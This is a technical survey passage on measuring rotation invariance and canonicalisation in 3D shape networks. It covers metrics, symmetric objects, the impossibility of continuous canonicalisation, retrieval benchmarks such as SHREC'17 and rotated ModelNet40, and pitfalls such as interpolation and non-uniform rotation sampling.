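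CC has a related weakness, since its formula doesn't rotate the inputs. If the test shapes are already aligned, a constant rotation gets the same CC as the human-made alignment. The CC test in the *Canonical Fields* comparison probably used aligned shapes. For monitors, Canonical Capsules had an IC of 2.35 and a CC of only 0.39 (all scores here are multiplied by 100). Taken literally, these scores mean that one monitor in two orientations ended up further from itself than different monitors did from each other, which is hard to explain if the CC test used random orientations. GEC avoids the problem. Its averages were 1.67 for CaFi-Net, 1.81 for ConDor, 2.59 for Canonical Capsules and 8.61 for PCA, which handled noisy points poorly.

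### Mirror images

Chamfer distance (CD) doesn't depend on which point lands where. Reflecting the triangle in the horizontal axis swaps the points −1+i and −1−i. The set of points is unchanged, so CD is 0. But two of the three points have moved by 2, so the root-mean-square error between corresponding points is √(8/3), or about 1.63.

ConDor can make this mistake because its training pushes E towards the nearest matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1, which can be a reflection. Sajnani and colleagues saw the effect when they used the frames for registration, finding the rotation that places one copy of an object on another. The table shows the version of ConDor trained on both full and partial shapes.

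| Method | Airplanes, RMSE | Airplanes, Chamfer | Chairs, RMSE | Chairs, Chamfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConDor | 0.201 | 0.014 | 0.280 | 0.023 |
| Canonical Capsules | 0.024 | 0.009 | 0.027 | 0.026 |
| PCA | 0.616 | 0.050 | 0.695 | 0.097 |

For chairs, ConDor has the lowest Chamfer distance, but its RMSE is ten times that of Canonical Capsules. Sajnani and colleagues argue that Chamfer distance is the fairer measure because it doesn't penalize a method for choosing between equivalent poses of a symmetric object. That is a good reason not to rely on RMSE alone. But a reflection is not a rigid transformation, and a robot that has to grasp the left side of an object must identify that side correctly. Checking whether the determinant of E is 1 or −1 would detect reflections directly.

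### Stability and consistency as angles

Katzir and colleagues measured the frames themselves, in degrees. For consistency, they fed N objects to the network in their human-made alignment and calculated how far each estimated rotation Rᵢ was from the mean R̄:

consistency = √(mean of ∠(Rᵢ, R̄)²).

For stability, they turned each object to k = 10 random orientations and measured the spread of the ten estimates Rᵢⱼ around their mean R̄ᵢ:

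stability = mean over objects of √(Σⱼ ∠(Rᵢⱼ, R̄ᵢ)²).

The stability formula makes sense only if Rᵢⱼ is the rotation left after removing the known random rotation. Otherwise an exactly equivariant frame would have a large spread and a constant frame would score 0. The result is called a standard deviation, but the printed formula sums the ten squared angles without dividing by ten. If the software does the same, the scores are √10 (about 3.2) times too large.

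| | Canonical Capsules | Compass | Katzir and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stability, airplanes | 7.42° | 13.81° | 0.002° |
| Stability, chairs | 4.79° | 12.01° | 0.004° |
| Consistency, airplanes | 45.76° | 71.43° | 49.97° |
| Consistency, chairs | 68.13° | 68.2° | 24.31° |

The equivariant encoder is almost perfectly stable, as its design guarantees, but its frames for different airplanes differ by about 50°, slightly more than those of Canonical Capsules. Both results are possible because a frame can follow each object's pose exactly and still point to the nose of one airplane and the tail of another.

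A consistency of 50° can also result from very different errors. All the airplanes might be off by about 50°, or 92.3% might be perfectly aligned and the other 7.7% turned by 180°, since 180° × √0.077 is about 50°. Katzir and colleagues also plotted the distribution of errors, which peaked at small angles for their method. Random frames would give a consistency of about 130°.

These angles have two further problems. The consistency test uses aligned inputs, so a method that always predicts the same rotation scores a perfect 0, as it does on GC, though the stability test would expose it. A half turn of a rectangular table also counts as a 180° error, although the table looks the same. Chamfer distance ignores this harmless difference, but it also ignores mirror images. Reporting GEC with the distribution of angles, after allowing for each object's symmetries, would cover most of these cases.

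### Symmetric objects and several candidate frames

A symmetric object has no unique pose, so no single frame is correct. An equivariant frame E(x) would also have to satisfy E(x) = gE(x) for every symmetry g of the object, but no rotation matrix does unless g is the identity.

ConDor therefore predicts five candidate frames and keeps the one that best reconstructs the input. A separate loss term pushes the candidates apart. Using five frames instead of one lowered IC from 0.069 to 0.040 for lamps and from 0.061 to 0.036 for tables. For tables, CC also fell, from 0.160 to 0.143, but GC hardly changed (0.075 and 0.074). The extra frames therefore made different tables overlap better without making the results much more consistent with the human-made alignment. The equation above applies to each candidate separately, so five frames can't solve the problem for an exactly symmetric object. They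 can help in practice because point clouds sampled from a surface are rarely exactly symmetric.

*Geometric Capsule Autoencoders for 3D Point Clouds* (Srivastava, Goh and Salakhutdinov, 2019) deliberately allows an object to have several canonical poses. Its model observes an object from several random viewpoints. One network moves each viewpoint to a new position, and another computes features from there. Training requires the features to agree but lets the viewpoints differ, so two viewpoints on opposite sides of a rectangular table can both stay where they are, because the table looks the same from each.

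One way to test whether a model has found a canonical pose is to rotate an object and compare the two estimated poses. The error is the remaining angle divided by 180°. One model tested this way groups points into parts and then combines the parts into an object. When the parts were rotated directly, its error was 0.023, or about 4°. A version trained with a single viewpoint reconstructed objects about as well, but its error was 0.259, or about 47°, so good reconstruction doesn't prove that a model has found a canonical pose.

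Rotating the original points gave a much larger error of 0.42, or 76°, the same as for PCA. It fell to 0.16 when the model made ten attempts and kept the one with the lowest Chamfer distance after alignment. But choosing the best attempt requires comparing the two point clouds, whereas a canonicaliser has to work on each object alone, so 0.42 is the relevant error. Srivastava and colleagues found that the model had learned several canonical poses, often along the principal axes, and that the starting orientation determined which one it reached.

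### Partial shapes

A depth camera records only the side of an object that faces it, and losing the other points changes both the centre and the frame. If the triangle loses its tip at 2, the two remaining points are −1+i and −1−i, and their average is −1 instead of 0. Without recentring, m is −2.83, so the frame points left instead of right. Recentring moves the points to i and −i, which makes m equal to 0 and leaves the frame undefined.

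Sajnani and colleagues trained ConDor on pairs of a full shape and the same shape with half its points sliced off. One loss term penalizes differences between the canonical version of the partial shape and the corresponding part of the full one. Another trains the network to predict how far the centre of the visible points is from the centre of the whole object. The average prediction error was 0.029 for objects that fit in a box with a diagonal of 1.

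On partial shapes, ConDor had an IC of 0.061 and a GC of 0.083, compared with 0.109 and 0.106 for PCA. The same ConDor model scored 0.031 and 0.071 on full shapes, so missing points roughly doubled its IC but had less effect on GC.

### Why a canonicaliser has to jump

Even without symmetric objects or missing points, a canonicaliser can't treat all similar shapes similarly. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, prove that for rotations of point clouds with enough points, no canonicaliser is continuous on all inputs. For some shapes, an arbitrarily small change causes a large change in the canonical version.

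A planar shape with a red point and a blue point around a fixed centre shows why. The red point is at distance cos s from the centre and the blue point is at distance sin s, for some angle s between 0° and 90°. The red point then moves once around the centre while the blue point stays still.

- If s = 0°, the blue point is at the centre, so moving the red point simply turns the whole shape. The frame must make one full turn.
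- If s = 90°, the red point is at the centre and the shape never changes. The frame makes no turns.
- For any s in between, the shape ends as it began, so a continuous frame must make a whole number of turns.

As s increases gradually from 0° to 90°, this whole number has to change from 1 to 0. A whole number can't change gradually, so the frame must jump somewhere. The points have different colours, so none of these shapes has a rotational symmetry that could explain the jump.

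If the frame comes from m, the jump occurs when s = 45° and the two points are on opposite sides of the centre. Their contributions cancel, so m = 0. When the red point moves slightly past this position, m reverses direction and the canonical shape turns by 180°. A different formula can move the jump to other shapes but can't remove it.

The theorem covers canonicalisers that accept every possible shape. A canonicaliser used only on mugs may avoid the problem if no mug lies near a jump, and the theorem doesn't establish how common shapes near a jump are. In Katzir and colleagues' encoder, a jump can occur at the last step, which replaces the estimated 3×3 matrix with the nearest matrix whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1. If the estimated matrix is singular, two or more such matrices are equally near.

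IC and the stability angle don't detect these jumps, because they compare rotated copies of the same points. An exactly equivariant network scores 0 even for a shape right next to a jump. Adding a little noise or sampling new points from the surface before each rotation would make the test more realistic.

Dym, Lawrence and Siegel's alternative is to use several frames with weights that change smoothly. In the example, one frame follows the direction of the red point and the other follows the blue one. If h is any continuous function of the shape, such as a classifier's score, the combined output is

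F(x) = w_red h(E_red⁻¹x) + w_blue h(E_blue⁻¹x),

where each weight is that point's share of the total distance from the centre. When the red point passes through the centre, its direction jumps, but its weight is 0 at that moment, so F doesn't jump. With two equal weights it generally would. ConDor's rule of keeping the best of five frames doesn't remove the jumps either, because the choice can switch abruptly from one frame to another.

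Dym, Lawrence and Siegel construct continuous weighted frames for rotations in any number of dimensions and for reorderings of points. However, h has to run once for each frame. Weighted frames also produce a continuous, invariant output rather than a single canonical pose, so they suit classification better than tasks such as building an aligned dataset.

### CanoVerse: people choose the pose

*CanoVerse* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, March 2026) presents a dataset of 320,000 aligned objects in 1,156 categories. The correct pose follows human convention. The team oriented one template object in each category, for example pointing a bicycle's front along the z-axis and its top along the y-axis. Software then used each remaining object's parts, overall shape, supporting surface and principal axes to propose five poses, and an annotator chose the one that best matched the template.

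The annotators processed 750,000 objects and discarded 51% for poor quality and 6% for pose errors, so the dataset may underrepresent objects that are hard to align. Ten people new to the task were trained and then tested on seven categories. The most skilled group took 2.6 seconds per object and had an average error of 5.9°, compared with 94.5 seconds and 3.7° for manual alignment in 3D software. For symmetric objects, Jin and colleagues specify one axis and angle of symmetry per category. A single setting can't be right for every object in a category that includes, for example, both round and rectangular tables.

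They also trained an existing network, VI-Net, to predict the canonical orientation from a point cloud. The table compares this network with PCA and with VI-Net trained on Objaverse-OA, an earlier aligned dataset of 14,800 objects. The real scans come from OmniObject3D, a separate dataset.

| Method and training data | Test objects | Within 10° | Within 30° | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
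| PCA | CanoVerse | 23.0% | 34.8% | 91° |
| VI-Net, Objaverse-OA | CanoVerse | 21.8% | 25.9% | 98° |
| VI-Net, CanoVerse | CanoVerse | 55.3% | 64.1% | 51° |
| VI-Net, Objaverse-OA | Real scans | 6.6% | 9.6% | 106° |
| VI-Net, CanoVerse | Real scans | 20.2% | 24.8% | 95° |

The network gets most CanoVerse objects nearly right and does about as badly as chance on the rest. If 64.1% of the errors are below 30° and the average error is 51°, the remaining errors must average between 121° and 141°. A random orientation would be wrong by 126.5° on average. By the same calculation, the network does about as badly as chance on three quarters of the objects in real scans.

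### CANIS: a generator sets the pose

Liu, Yao and Hou (2026), in *CANIS*, took a different approach in August 2026. They let a pretrained generative model define the canonical pose. The model, TRELLIS-OA, turns a picture of an object into a 3D shape that should be upright and facing forwards. CANIS canonicalises an object in four steps:

1. Render the object from four viewpoints and select the most informative picture.
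2. Use this picture, with some guidance from the object's shape, to generate a similar object in the model's canonical pose.
3. Match regions of the two objects by finding which parts of each correspond to the same part of the picture.
4. Calculate the rotation that best aligns the matched regions, and apply it to the original object.

No step requires training on the test categories or a template for each category. The table shows averages over 24 categories of Toys4K, a set of 3D toy models, and 12 categories of Objaverse-OA.

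| Method | Toys4K, IC | Toys4K, CC | Objaverse-OA, IC | Objaverse-OA, CC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CANIS | 0.052 | 0.083 | 0.032 | 0.086 |
| Canonical Capsules | 0.064 | 0.098 | 0.082 | 0.134 |
| ConDor | – | – | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| TRELLIS-OA alone | 0.144 | 0.216 | – | – |

TRELLIS-OA alone does much worse than CANIS, so the matching steps contribute a lot. But IC and CC only measure whether CANIS's results are consistent with each other, not whether the objects face forwards. The CC test may also have used objects that started in similar orientations. For pencils, CC was 0.003 and IC was 0.030, the same implausible pattern as for the monitors.

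Better evidence comes from classifiers that other researchers had trained on aligned objects. One of these, PointNeXt, correctly classified 94.0% of the objects in ModelNet40, another collection of 3D models, in their original orientations. Random rotations reduced its accuracy to 12.0%, and canonicalising the rotated objects with CANIS raised it to 93.2%. This suggests that the generator's poses usually match the human-made ones closely enough for recognition, although a classifier's accuracy may not fall when a symmetric object is turned the wrong way.

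CANIS takes 22 seconds per object. Liu and colleagues report that it can fail when much of the object is hidden, or when symmetric or repeated parts look too similar to tell apart in the picture.

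## Retrieving the same shape in any orientation

Shape retrieval tests whether similar shapes have similar features even when they face different ways. The tester runs the encoder on a query shape, such as a chair, and ranks a collection of other shapes, called the gallery, by how close their features are to the query's. In most benchmarks, any shape from the query's category counts as correct. Pose should make no difference, unlike in the earlier retrieval test, where the correct match was one object in a particular pose.

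### Scoring a ranking

Precision at rank k is the share of the first k results that are correct. Average precision (AP) is the mean of the precisions at the ranks where correct shapes appear. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean AP over all queries.

Suppose an encoder outputs a number s for the shape and a code 10e^{iα} for the pose, where α is the direction the shape faces. The query is a chair with s = 0 and α = 0°. The gallery contains three other chairs and two tables.

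| Gallery shape | s | Distance if all face the same way | Turned by | Distance after turning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chair A | 1 | 1 | 180° | 20.0 |
| Table B | 2 | 2 | 0° | 2.0 |
| Chair C | 3 | 3 | 90° | 14.5 |
| Chair D | 4 | 4 | 30° | 6.5 |
| Table E | 5 | 5 | 60° | 11.2 |

When all the shapes face the same way, the chairs rank 1st, 3rd and 4th, so AP = (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/4)/3 = 0.81. After the gallery shapes turn, the order is B, D, E, C, A. The chairs now rank 2nd, 4th and 5th, and AP = (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/5)/3 = 0.53.

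Random rankings of this gallery have an average AP of 0.73, because most of the shapes are chairs. In a large gallery, the chance baseline is close to the share of correct shapes.

The drop in mAP when the same shapes appear in random orientations, 0.27 here, is informative about invariance. The aligned score doesn't measure invariance because, when every shape has the same pose, the pose code adds nothing to any distance, and even multiplying it by 1,000 wouldn't change the ranking.

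### What the wrong neighbours show

After the turn, the query's nearest neighbour is Table B, which matches its pose but not its category. Errors like this show that pose affects the distance between features more than category does.

Sanghi (2020), in *Info3D*, retrieved the five nearest neighbours of a query shape using an autoencoder from an earlier system, Latent-GAN. The neighbours tended to share the query's pose and sometimes came from another category. This is expected, because an autoencoder can't reconstruct a turned shape without storing its pose. Sanghi's own method has no decoder, and trains an encoder to give a shape and a rotated copy similar features while pushing the features of other shapes away. The neighbours it retrieved were more similar in kind to the query and had varied poses.

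These were only a few illustrated examples, but Sanghi also ran two clustering tests. In the first, Sanghi took ten shapes in 50 random orientations each and checked whether a standard clustering algorithm grouped the 500 sets of features by shape. The score was adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for a perfect grouping and about 0 for a random one. Info3D scored 1.0 and the autoencoder 0.555.

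The second test grouped ModelNet40 shapes by category. The autoencoder's score fell from 0.646 on aligned shapes to 0.197 on rotated ones, even though the rotated test used a version trained on rotated shapes. Info3D's score fell from 0.677 to 0.496. Recognising ten individual shapes in any orientation is therefore much easier than grouping thousands of shapes by category.

A tester who knows the rotations can also measure the angle between the orientations of each query and its wrong neighbours. An average well below the 126.5° expected by chance would suggest that pose is causing the errors.

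### SHREC'17

The largest test of this kind was a contest that Savva, Yu and colleagues (2017) describe in *SHREC’17 Track Large-Scale 3D Shape Retrieval from ShapeNet Core55*. It used 51,162 models in 55 categories, with 10,265 reserved for the final test. In the "normal" track, all the models were upright and facing forwards. In the "perturbed" track, each model had a rotation drawn uniformly from SO(3). For each query, a team returned up to 1,000 shapes in order of similarity.

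The contest ranked methods by the average of two versions of mAP. The micro version gives every query equal weight, so large categories dominate it. The macro version averages within each category first, then gives every category equal weight. The difference matters because the training set's largest category had 5,876 shapes and its smallest had 39.

The table shows this combined score for six methods from the contest paper and a later one by Esteves.

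| Method | Aligned | Rotated | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RotationNet | 0.678 | 0.467 | 0.211 |
| MVCNN (from the 2016 contest) | 0.651 | 0.451 | 0.200 |
| Improved GIFT | 0.649 | 0.487 | 0.162 |
| ReVGG | 0.623 | 0.557 | 0.066 |
| DLAN | 0.570 | 0.566 | 0.004 |
| VoxelNet | 0.212 | 0.028 | 0.184 |
| Equivariant multi-view network, 60 views | 0.717 | 0.621 | 0.096 |

RotationNet won the aligned track but came fourth among the 2017 entries in the rotated track, which DLAN won. DLAN's score hardly dropped because the method cuts a shape into small regions and rotates each one to its own principal axes before computing features. VoxelNet's score fell less than RotationNet's in absolute terms, but it fell by 87%. A method with a low aligned score can't drop far, so reports should give both scores along with the drop.

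Some teams used different systems for the two tracks, so their drops in score don't measure the invariance of a single encoder. RotationNet's team trained separate networks on rotated shapes, and their score still fell by 0.211. ReVGG's team canonicalised the shapes before retrieval, but only in the rotated track.

Many of the scores also depend on a classifier. For each query, RotationNet returned the shapes with the same predicted category, ordered by the classifier's scores, without comparing their features with the query's. *O-CNN* (2017), which uses the previous year's contest data, collects all shapes with the query's label and sorts them by feature distance. *Equivariant Multi-View Networks* (2019), the published version of Esteves's method in the table, also returns the shapes classified as the query's category.

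Esteves shows how much such choices matter on a rotated version of ModelNet40. The equivariant network had 82.6% mAP and 91.0% classification accuracy. Adding a loss that pulls shapes of the same category together, and moving shapes of the predicted category to the top of the list, raised mAP to 88.6% but accuracy only to 91.1%. To measure only the geometry of the features, a tester should rank the whole gallery by distance, without using the predicted category.

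Retrieval can also reveal differences that classification accuracy may not show. A control network that simply pooled the same 60 views reached 90.7% accuracy, nearly as high as the equivariant network's, but its mAP was only 78.2%. Classification only requires a shape to be on the right side of a boundary, whereas mAP depends on the whole ranking.

### Rotated ModelNet40 and spherical CNNs

ModelNet40 contains 12,311 models in 40 categories. Researchers commonly use it to test classification under three protocols, named after the rotations in training and testing:

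- **z/z:** rotations about the vertical axis in both.
- **SO(3)/SO(3):** arbitrary rotations in both.
- **z/SO(3):** vertical-axis rotations in training and arbitrary rotations in testing.

The z/SO(3) protocol tests whether a network can handle orientations unlike those in its training data. *Hierarchical Direction Perception via Atomic Dot-Product Operators for Rotation-Invariant Point Clouds Learning* (2025) still treats it as the best indicator of generalisation.

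Esteves used these protocols to test spherical CNNs. The method casts rays outwards from an object's centre and records the distance to the surface in each direction and the angle at which the ray meets it. This turns the object into a function on a sphere. Spherical convolutions process this function, and averaging the result over all directions gives nearly invariant features. The table shows the percentage of test objects that each network classified correctly.

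| Network | z/z | SO(3)/SO(3) | z/SO(3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointNet | 89.2 | 83.6 | 14.7 |
| PointNet++ | 89.3 | 85.0 | 28.6 |
| RotationNet, 20 views | 92.4 | 80.0 | 20.2 |
| MVCNN, 12 views | 89.5 | 77.6 | 70.1 |
| MVCNN, 80 views | 90.2 | 86.0 | 81.5 |
| Spherical CNN | 88.3 | 87.4 | 82.6 |

RotationNet was the most accurate under z/z but among the least accurate under z/SO(3). MVCNN did almost as well as the spherical CNN by combining 80 views of each object, but it had 99 million parameters, compared with the spherical CNN's 0.5 million.

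The spherical CNN's accuracy still fell by 5.7 points between z/z and z/SO(3), partly because of how it samples the sphere. The version in the table uses cells of equal area. A version that used equal steps of latitude and longitude lost 10.3 points. Such a grid is finer near the poles, so tilting an object changes how finely the grid samples each part, while turning it about the vertical axis does not.

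On the rotated track of SHREC'17, the spherical CNN scored 0.567, about the same as DLAN, which has 17 times as many parameters. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but much newer encoders show the same drops.

### Pretrained encoders

*RI-Mamba* (Nguyen, de Silva Edirimuni and colleagues, 2026) tested encoders trained to match about 123,000 3D objects with pictures and descriptions. Without further training, the encoders were tested on OmniObject3D, with 1,251 objects as queries and another 4,571 as the gallery. PointBERT and DuoMamba are standard encoders, and the other three are rotation-invariant by design. The table shows mAP as a percentage.

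| Encoder | Neither rotated | Queries rotated | Both rotated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointBERT | 49.8 | 21.9 | 24.4 |
| DuoMamba | 46.8 | 19.9 | 25.3 |
| LocoTrans | 39.8 | 39.5 | 39.6 |
| RI-Transformer | 43.6 | 43.6 | 43.8 |
| RI-Mamba | 47.6 | 47.6 | 47.5 |

PointBERT had the highest mAP on aligned shapes but lost about half of it under rotation. More pretraining data hardly reduced the drop, which was 25.4 points with the larger set and 27.7 points (from 43.1% to 15.4%) with only 52,000 objects.

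Both standard encoders did better when the queries and gallery were both rotated than when only the queries were. The angle between a query and a gallery shape is equally random in both cases, so the encoders would have done equally well if only this angle mattered. The difference suggests that unfamiliar orientations also shift the features as a group, away from those of aligned shapes.

Classification shows similar drops. *HFBRI-MAE* (2025) reports that Point-MAE, an encoder pretrained to reconstruct missing parts of point clouds, classified 91.8% of aligned test objects correctly but only 24.2% of rotated ones after training on aligned ModelNet40 objects. PointGPT's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 40.5%. Training on arbitrary rotations raised accuracy on rotated objects to 81.5% for Point-MAE and 86.2% for PointGPT. *RI-MAE* (2024) found the same pattern on real scans, where Point-MAE scored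 88.3% under z/z, 85.4% under SO(3)/SO(3) and 23.8% under z/SO(3).

Scores from different papers may not be comparable, even under the same protocol. *HFBRI-MAE* reports 70.2% for PointNet when it is trained with vertical-axis rotations and tested with arbitrary ones, whereas Esteves reports 14.7%. Differences in training or in how the rotations were generated might explain the gap, but comparing drops in score only within one paper is safer.

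Training on more rotations can nearly remove the drop in accuracy on rotated objects while lowering accuracy at every angle. Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2026), in *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, trained five standard networks on wide rotations about all three axes. They tested the networks on 300 objects from ten ModelNet40 categories, turning each object in 10° steps about four axes. On average, PointMLP, the best of the five, was 3.7 percentage points less accurate than RIConv++, a network with built-in rotation invariance, and PointNet++ was 10.4 points less accurate. These gaps were present at 0° and changed little with the angle. Training on wider rotations also reduced the accuracy of another network, DGCNN, on unrotated objects from 95.0% to 84.7%.

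### Success without invariance

Retrieval can work without an invariant encoder if the gallery contains each shape in many orientations. Suppose the gallery in the chair example stores every shape at 30° intervals, and the tester ranks the shapes by their closest copies. If the query turns by 15°, the closest copy of every shape differs from it by 15° in orientation. The pose code then adds the same amount to every squared distance, so the ranking is the same as for aligned shapes and AP returns to 0.81, even though the encoder is still far from invariant.

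This takes many more copies in three dimensions, where guaranteeing one within 15° of any orientation requires more than 1,000 copies of each shape. *O-CNN* uses a smaller version of the idea, pooling the features from 12 poses of each object into one vector.

A large category can have a similar effect by chance. Among 1,000 chairs in random orientations, an average of seven or eight will be within 30° of the query's orientation. An encoder that responds mostly to pose might therefore return chairs for all of the top five results and appear invariant. mAP is less prone to this error because it also depends on how highly the chairs in other orientations rank.

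### Invariance without success

An encoder can also be perfectly invariant and still retrieve the wrong shapes. A constant encoder has no drop, and the sorted radii are the same for the triangle with points 2, −1+i and −1−i as for the one with points 2, √2i and −√2i.

Chowdhury and colleagues give a realistic example in which RISurConv, another network with built-in invariance, was about equally accurate at every angle, but that accuracy was only 69% to 78%. Its training had gone wrong when they added a loss meant to make it robust to rotation, noise and missing points. Introducing the loss gradually fixed the problem.

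Encoders can also lose shape information in the step that makes them invariant. Many divide a shape into patches and rotate each patch to its own reference orientation, which discards information about how the patches fit together. A T and an L made from the same two bars could then have identical features. *RI-MAE* avoids this by also encoding the patches' relative orientations and positions, neither of which changes when the whole object turns. Without this information, its accuracy on rotated real scans fell from 91.6% to 82.6%. Nguyen and colleagues found that removing similar information from RI-Mamba, along with the component that uses it, reduced its accuracy on OmniObject3D from 14.7% to 8.2%.

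Category-level mAP can miss some of this loss because it counts any chair as a correct match for any other. SHREC'17 therefore included a second measure that gives more credit for matching subcategories, such as fighter jets among airplanes. Searching for one specific shape is an even stricter test. Nguyen and colleagues used written descriptions to search for particular chairs and tables. RI-Mamba ranked the right one first 13.9% of the time when the shapes were aligned and 13.2% when they were rotated. The figures for SCA3D, a standard method that also learns from labelled parts, were 13.7% and 2.2%.

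## Errors that come from the test inputs

A test of invariance or equivariance compares two inputs that should differ only in pose. If rotating the input also damages it, or if the tester chooses unrepresentative angles or objects, the score can be wrong even when the network handles pose correctly.

### What rotation does to an image

A quarter turn of a square image moves every pixel exactly onto a pixel position. Most other turns move pixels to positions between the old ones, so the software has to interpolate, estimating each value from its neighbours. This blurs fine detail. For example, if a row of pixels alternates between 0 and 1, linear interpolation halfway between neighbours gives 0.5 everywhere, and the pattern disappears.

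Rotating an image also cuts off its corners. After a 45° turn, 17% of a square image lies outside the frame, and the software has to fill an equal area with black or some other invented content. A network may respond to the black corners even if it handles the object correctly. Kvinge and colleagues avoid this by applying a circular mask to every image, rotated or not, so that both versions show the same region. They also leave out the digit 9 because it looks like an upside-down 6. Rotating either digit can change the correct answer, so a change in the output isn't necessarily a mistake.

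Interpolation can also make networks with built-in equivariance look worse than they are. Kvinge and colleagues found that the equivariance of individual channels declined from block to block in their networks designed for 45° turns, and they suspect that interpolation errors accumulated. Point clouds need no interpolation, so they don't have this problem.

### The resampling floor

Schlesinger and colleagues measured the error that rotation causes on its own by calculating 1 − CKA between raw images and their rotated copies, without any network. They call this value the resampling floor. It is exactly 0 for a quarter turn, which only reorders the pixels and so doesn't affect CKA. At other angles, it is the amount of damage from the rotation, as measured by CKA.

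The table compares the floor with the error of a steerable layer that has 16 built-in rotations. The inputs were 128 images of digits on a 29 × 29 grid.

| Turn | Raw pixels | Layer's features | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | – |
| 22.5° | 0.00011 | 0.00032 | 2.8 |
| 45° | 0.00013 | 0.00054 | 4.1 |
| 67.5° | 0.00011 | 0.00026 | 2.3 |

The layer's error is about three times the floor, but it fell to 0.00005 or less on a 57 × 57 grid and rounded to zero on a 113 × 113 grid. Schlesinger and colleagues therefore conclude that all of the error at these angles came from the sampling. By contrast, the peaks of 0.04 to 0.51 that they found between networks' built-in angles are at least 300 times the floor, so interpolation can't explain them.

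The tester should not subtract the floor from a network's score, because the network can amplify the damage, as this layer did, or suppress it. Instead, if a network's error is only a few times the floor, the tester should repeat the measurement on a finer grid before attributing the error to the network.

Each metric also needs its own floor, because interpolation barely affects CKA but does affect distances. In Schlesinger and colleagues' aliasing test, interpolation caused the equivariance error of 0.134 at full resolution, and the error for a quarter turn was 0. A simple way to get a floor for distances is to rotate an image by 45° twice and compare the result with an exact quarter turn. Any difference comes from interpolation and the corners lost in rotation.

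### Drawing rotations evenly

Three-dimensional tests usually average over random rotations. The tester should draw these rotations uniformly from SO(3), which means that applying the same extra rotation to every sample would not change their distribution.

Drawing three Euler angles evenly does not distribute rotations evenly. In one version, the angles describe a turn about the vertical axis, a tilt θ between 0° and 180°, and another turn about the vertical axis. The tilt is the angle between the object's top and straight up. The possible directions of the top form a sphere, which has less area near its poles than around its equator, so an even distribution must weight each tilt by sin θ, as *Approximation to uniform distribution in SO(3)* (2019) states. If the tester draws θ evenly, the top points within 30° of straight up or straight down 33% of the time instead of 13%. The test then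 contains too many nearly upright objects, which the network often performs best on.

The tester can correct this by drawing cos θ evenly between −1 and 1 and the other two angles evenly over a full turn. *Fitting the grain orientation distribution of a polycrystalline material* (2022) gives this rule for crystal orientations. An easier method is to draw four numbers from a standard normal distribution and divide each by the length of the vector they form, which gives a unit quaternion with no preferred direction.

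Choosing a random axis and a uniformly distributed angle is also wrong. In a uniform sample of rotations, the density of the angle t is proportional to sin²(t/2), so only 0.75% of rotations are smaller than 30°. Drawing the angle uniformly between 0° and 180° raises that share to 17% and lowers the average angle from 126.5° to 90°. A network that handles small rotations well will then appear more invariant than it is.

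### Angles that the test leaves out

Testing a limited range of angles can be appropriate if the network will only see that range, but the result doesn't apply to other angles. Cooper and Harari (2021), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, studied how well networks recognise objects in orientations missing from their training data. Increasing the number of familiar objects in training helped, but only in orientations that were in-plane rotations of familiar orientations. A test that only rotates the picture would miss the orientations where the networks failed to improve.

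Coarse steps can also hide failures. Suppose a unit outputs cos 4α, where α is the direction the triangle from the earlier sections points. The output is 1 at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, so the unit passes a test of quarter turns, even though its output is −1 at 45°. Testing eight evenly spaced angles would reveal this failure, but not that of a unit that outputs cos 8α. Random angles avoid this problem but require interpolation, which quarter turns don't, so it makes sense to use both.

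Some failures occur over such a small range of angles that even a large random sample contains few examples of them. Xiang and Li (2020), in *Revisiting the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks*, trained a network to convert rotation matrices to quaternions. They prove that any continuous network must be wrong by 180° for at least one rotation. As an object makes a full turn, the quaternion that describes its rotation changes continuously from q to −q, but the network's input returns to its starting value. The output must return to its starting value too, so at some point in the turn its error must reach 180°. In a test on 100 million random rotations, the average error was 0.33°, but the largest was 179.9995°.

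### Scoring symmetric objects

A square table with four identical legs looks the same after a quarter turn. Suppose its legs are at (±1, ±1) when seen from above. If the table is at 0° and a network estimates 90°, the estimate is correct, because the two poses are indistinguishable. But the ordinary error is 90°, and each leg is 2 units from its estimated position.

Brégier and colleagues therefore define the distance between two poses as the smallest distance over the object's symmetries:

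d = min over S of √(mean of ‖T₁x − T₂Sx‖²).

Here T₁ and T₂ are rigid transformations that produce the two poses, S is one of the object's symmetries, and the mean is over the object's points x. The table below applies this formula to the four legs, for estimates of 90° and 100°.

| Symmetry S | Angle, 90° estimate | Distance | Angle, 100° estimate | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 90° | 2.00 | 100° | 2.17 |
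| 90° | 0° | 0 | 10° | 0.25 |
| 180° | 90° | 2.00 | 80° | 1.82 |
| 270° | 180° | 2.83 | 170° | 2.82 |

The correct error is the smallest in each column, which is 0° for the first estimate and 10° for the second. If one leg were red, only the 0° turn would leave the table looking the same, and the errors would be 90° and 100°.

Allowing for symmetry also lowers the error expected from random guessing. For turns about the vertical axis, a square table's error can't exceed 45°, and random guesses are off by 22.5° on average, compared with 90° for a chair. An average error of 20° would therefore be good for chairs but close to chance for square tables.

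When a test compares features, the tester should instead leave out turns that produce the same set of points, such as a quarter turn of the table. Any encoder that ignores the order of the points gives identical features after such a turn, so its invariance error is 0. Including these turns makes every encoder look more invariant.

All this requires a list of each object's symmetries. *BOP Challenge 2020 on 6D Object Localization* (Hodaň, Sundermeyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how a large pose-estimation contest makes one. The organisers first find every rigid transformation that leaves the shape within a tolerance of its original position. The tolerance is 15 mm or 10% of the object's diameter, whichever is larger. They then decide by eye which of these transformations the object's surface texture rules out. *KASALv2* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates the process. Its software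 searches for an axis about which the shape repeatedly matches itself, counts the matches in a full turn, and then checks for further axes. It was correct for 94.75% of 438 symmetric objects and mislabelled about 23.

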